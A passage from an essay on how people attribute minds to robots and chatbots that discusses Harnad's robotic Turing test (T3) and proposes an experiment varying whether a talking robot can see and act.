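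The companion video raised the overall average by 0.36 points, a *d* of about 0.4, although every group rated the same models. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, and it appeared again nine months later in a study of 604 people. A few minutes of description can therefore change mind ratings by about as much as many experiments on bodies try to detect. A team that compares a robot with a chatbot has to introduce both in the same words, or the introduction could produce the result. The two surveys date from November 2024 and August 2025, so people were judging weaker models than those in use now.

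Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that coherent conversation is enough for children to anthropomorphize a chatbot, even when nothing looks human. They base this on chatbots that appear as nonhuman characters, including fantasy figures. These characters still have a look and a personality, so they show that a human appearance is unnecessary, but not that conversation is enough by itself. The review also accepted interviews and observations, so a study could be included without comparing a chatbot that talks coherently with one that doesn't. It also covers anthropomorphism in general rather than mind attribution specifically.

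A next step could be to have some people talk to a model in a chat window and others talk to the same model in a robot. Comparing the two groups would show how much the whole robot adds to people's impression of a mind, but not which of its features are responsible, because the robot brings a face, a voice, a presence in the room and physical abilities all at once.

### From what people judge to what a test should require

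What leads people to see a mind in a robot may not be a good reason to think it has one. McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, point out that eyes, faces, humanlike voices and lifelike movement affect people's gut reactions to a robot even when it is no more intelligent than an iPad. When courts learn that jurors favor good-looking defendants, they keep their standard of proof and try to prevent looks from influencing the verdict, much as Turing put the players in another room so the judge couldn't see them. Similarly, a bias toward faces is a reason to choose or instruct the judges of T3 more carefully, not a reason to drop the test.

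A null effect of presence doesn't count against T3 either, because a robot's abilities don't depend on where the judge is.

But part of Harnad's argument is factual. Experiments can test whether people really use others' behavior to decide whether they have minds, and whether physical abilities affect those decisions. They can't test Harnad's further claim that nobody has a better basis for crediting others with minds, because that claim is about what counts as a good reason, and most people could be wrong about that.

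Harnad uses the factual part to justify choosing T3 over T2 and T4. He considers T2 too weak because people do more than talk, and T4 too strong because people don't scan their friends' brains to decide whether they have minds. Huebner's results cast some doubt on the second reason, since what was inside a being's head affected whether his readers thought it felt pain. Chatbots might cast doubt on the first reason if people come to see as much mind in a machine that only talks as in one that can also see and act.

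Harnad's best reply is that people take words as a sign that the writer has other human abilities too. Letters from a pen pal are convincing because the reader assumes the writer can also see the rain and lick the envelope. People can no longer assume this once they learn that the writer is a language model, which could be why they rate its capacity to feel so low. On this view, people rely on physical abilities all the time when they judge whether something has a mind, but rarely notice because in humans those abilities usually accompany speech.

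Paralysis is a difficult case for this reply. When an accident leaves a friend unable to move, nobody concludes that the friend no longer has a mind. Harnad could answer that the friend's earlier life already showed that they have one, or that people know what kind of being the friend is. The second answer would be a large concession, though, because it means that people sometimes judge by kind rather than by performance.

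Harnad could also stop relying on ordinary judgment. In *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011), he holds that science can explain what people do but will never explain why they feel, and he credits Turing with setting the agenda for explaining what people do. T3 then becomes an engineering goal, to build something that can do everything a person can, and no finding about robots' faces could undermine it.

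However, a goal for engineers is not a criterion for crediting a machine with a mind. In *Why a disposition to feel and then to do*, Harnad calls the causal role of feeling in doing "ostensibly superfluous". If a machine could do everything without feeling anything, then giving eyes and arms to a machine that talks well is not in itself evidence that it feels. That evidence has to come from a further argument, such as symbol grounding, the Chinese Room, or the robot's likeness to beings that do feel, which is also a basis on which people judge one another.

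### An experiment that changes only sensing and acting

Harnad's reply leads to a testable prediction. If people treat physical abilities as evidence of a mind, they should give higher mind ratings to a talking robot that visibly sees and handles things than to an otherwise identical robot that doesn't, even when both say the same things.

Suppose every visitor meets IVO in the same room and hears the same introduction. Each visitor talks with IVO for five minutes, and a language model writes IVO's replies. In every group, the model receives only the spoken words, so a working camera can't improve the conversation. IVO and the visitor then sort ten objects into two boxes. Before each round, the visitor reads the object's position aloud from a card, and IVO answers with the same sentence in every group. Its arm then reaches toward the object.

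| | IVO grips the object and moves it | IVO points and a motorized tray moves it |
|---|---|---|
| The camera guides the arm | Sees and acts | Sees only |
| The card guides the arm | Acts only | Neither |

Two of the ten cards give the wrong position for the object. The arm still goes to the object when the camera is on, but goes to an empty spot on the table when it is off. This shows visitors whether IVO can see. It also makes the versions without sight look clumsy, so the two versions with sight should also fail twice, for instance because the gripper slips or the tray sticks. Otherwise the team might only be measuring what people think of a robot that makes mistakes.

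The main outcomes are visitors' separate ratings of IVO's agency and experience. Visitors aren't asked to rate seeing or moving, because their answers might only show whether they noticed that the camera works. At the end, visitors also say what they think IVO could see and do, because some will assume that a robot with an arm can pick things up even if it never does.

To show that sight changes the ratings by less than a *d* of 0.2, the study needs about 429 visitors who meet a version with sight and 429 who meet one without, or 215 in each of the four groups. A fifth group can meet a version that sees and acts but converses much worse, to check that the scale is sensitive enough.

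Higher ratings for the versions that see or act would support Harnad's claim about what people count as evidence of a mind, but wouldn't show that people are right to count it. If neither ability changes the ratings by 0.2 or more, people apparently ignore both in a short meeting with a machine that talks well. Harnad could then no longer use everyday practice as a reason to demand more than T2, though the result might be different over a lifelong acquaintance.

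The design leaves out one T3 requirement, talking about what one sees. A second experiment could add it by having IVO describe objects that visitors bring from home. In one group, IVO would describe the objects using its own camera. In the other, a technician would look at each object and type a description for IVO to say aloud. The technician should be typing in plain view in both groups, so that only the source of the words differs. The team could then see whether people care that a robot's words come from its own senses, as they should if they share the intuition behind Harnad's grounding argument.
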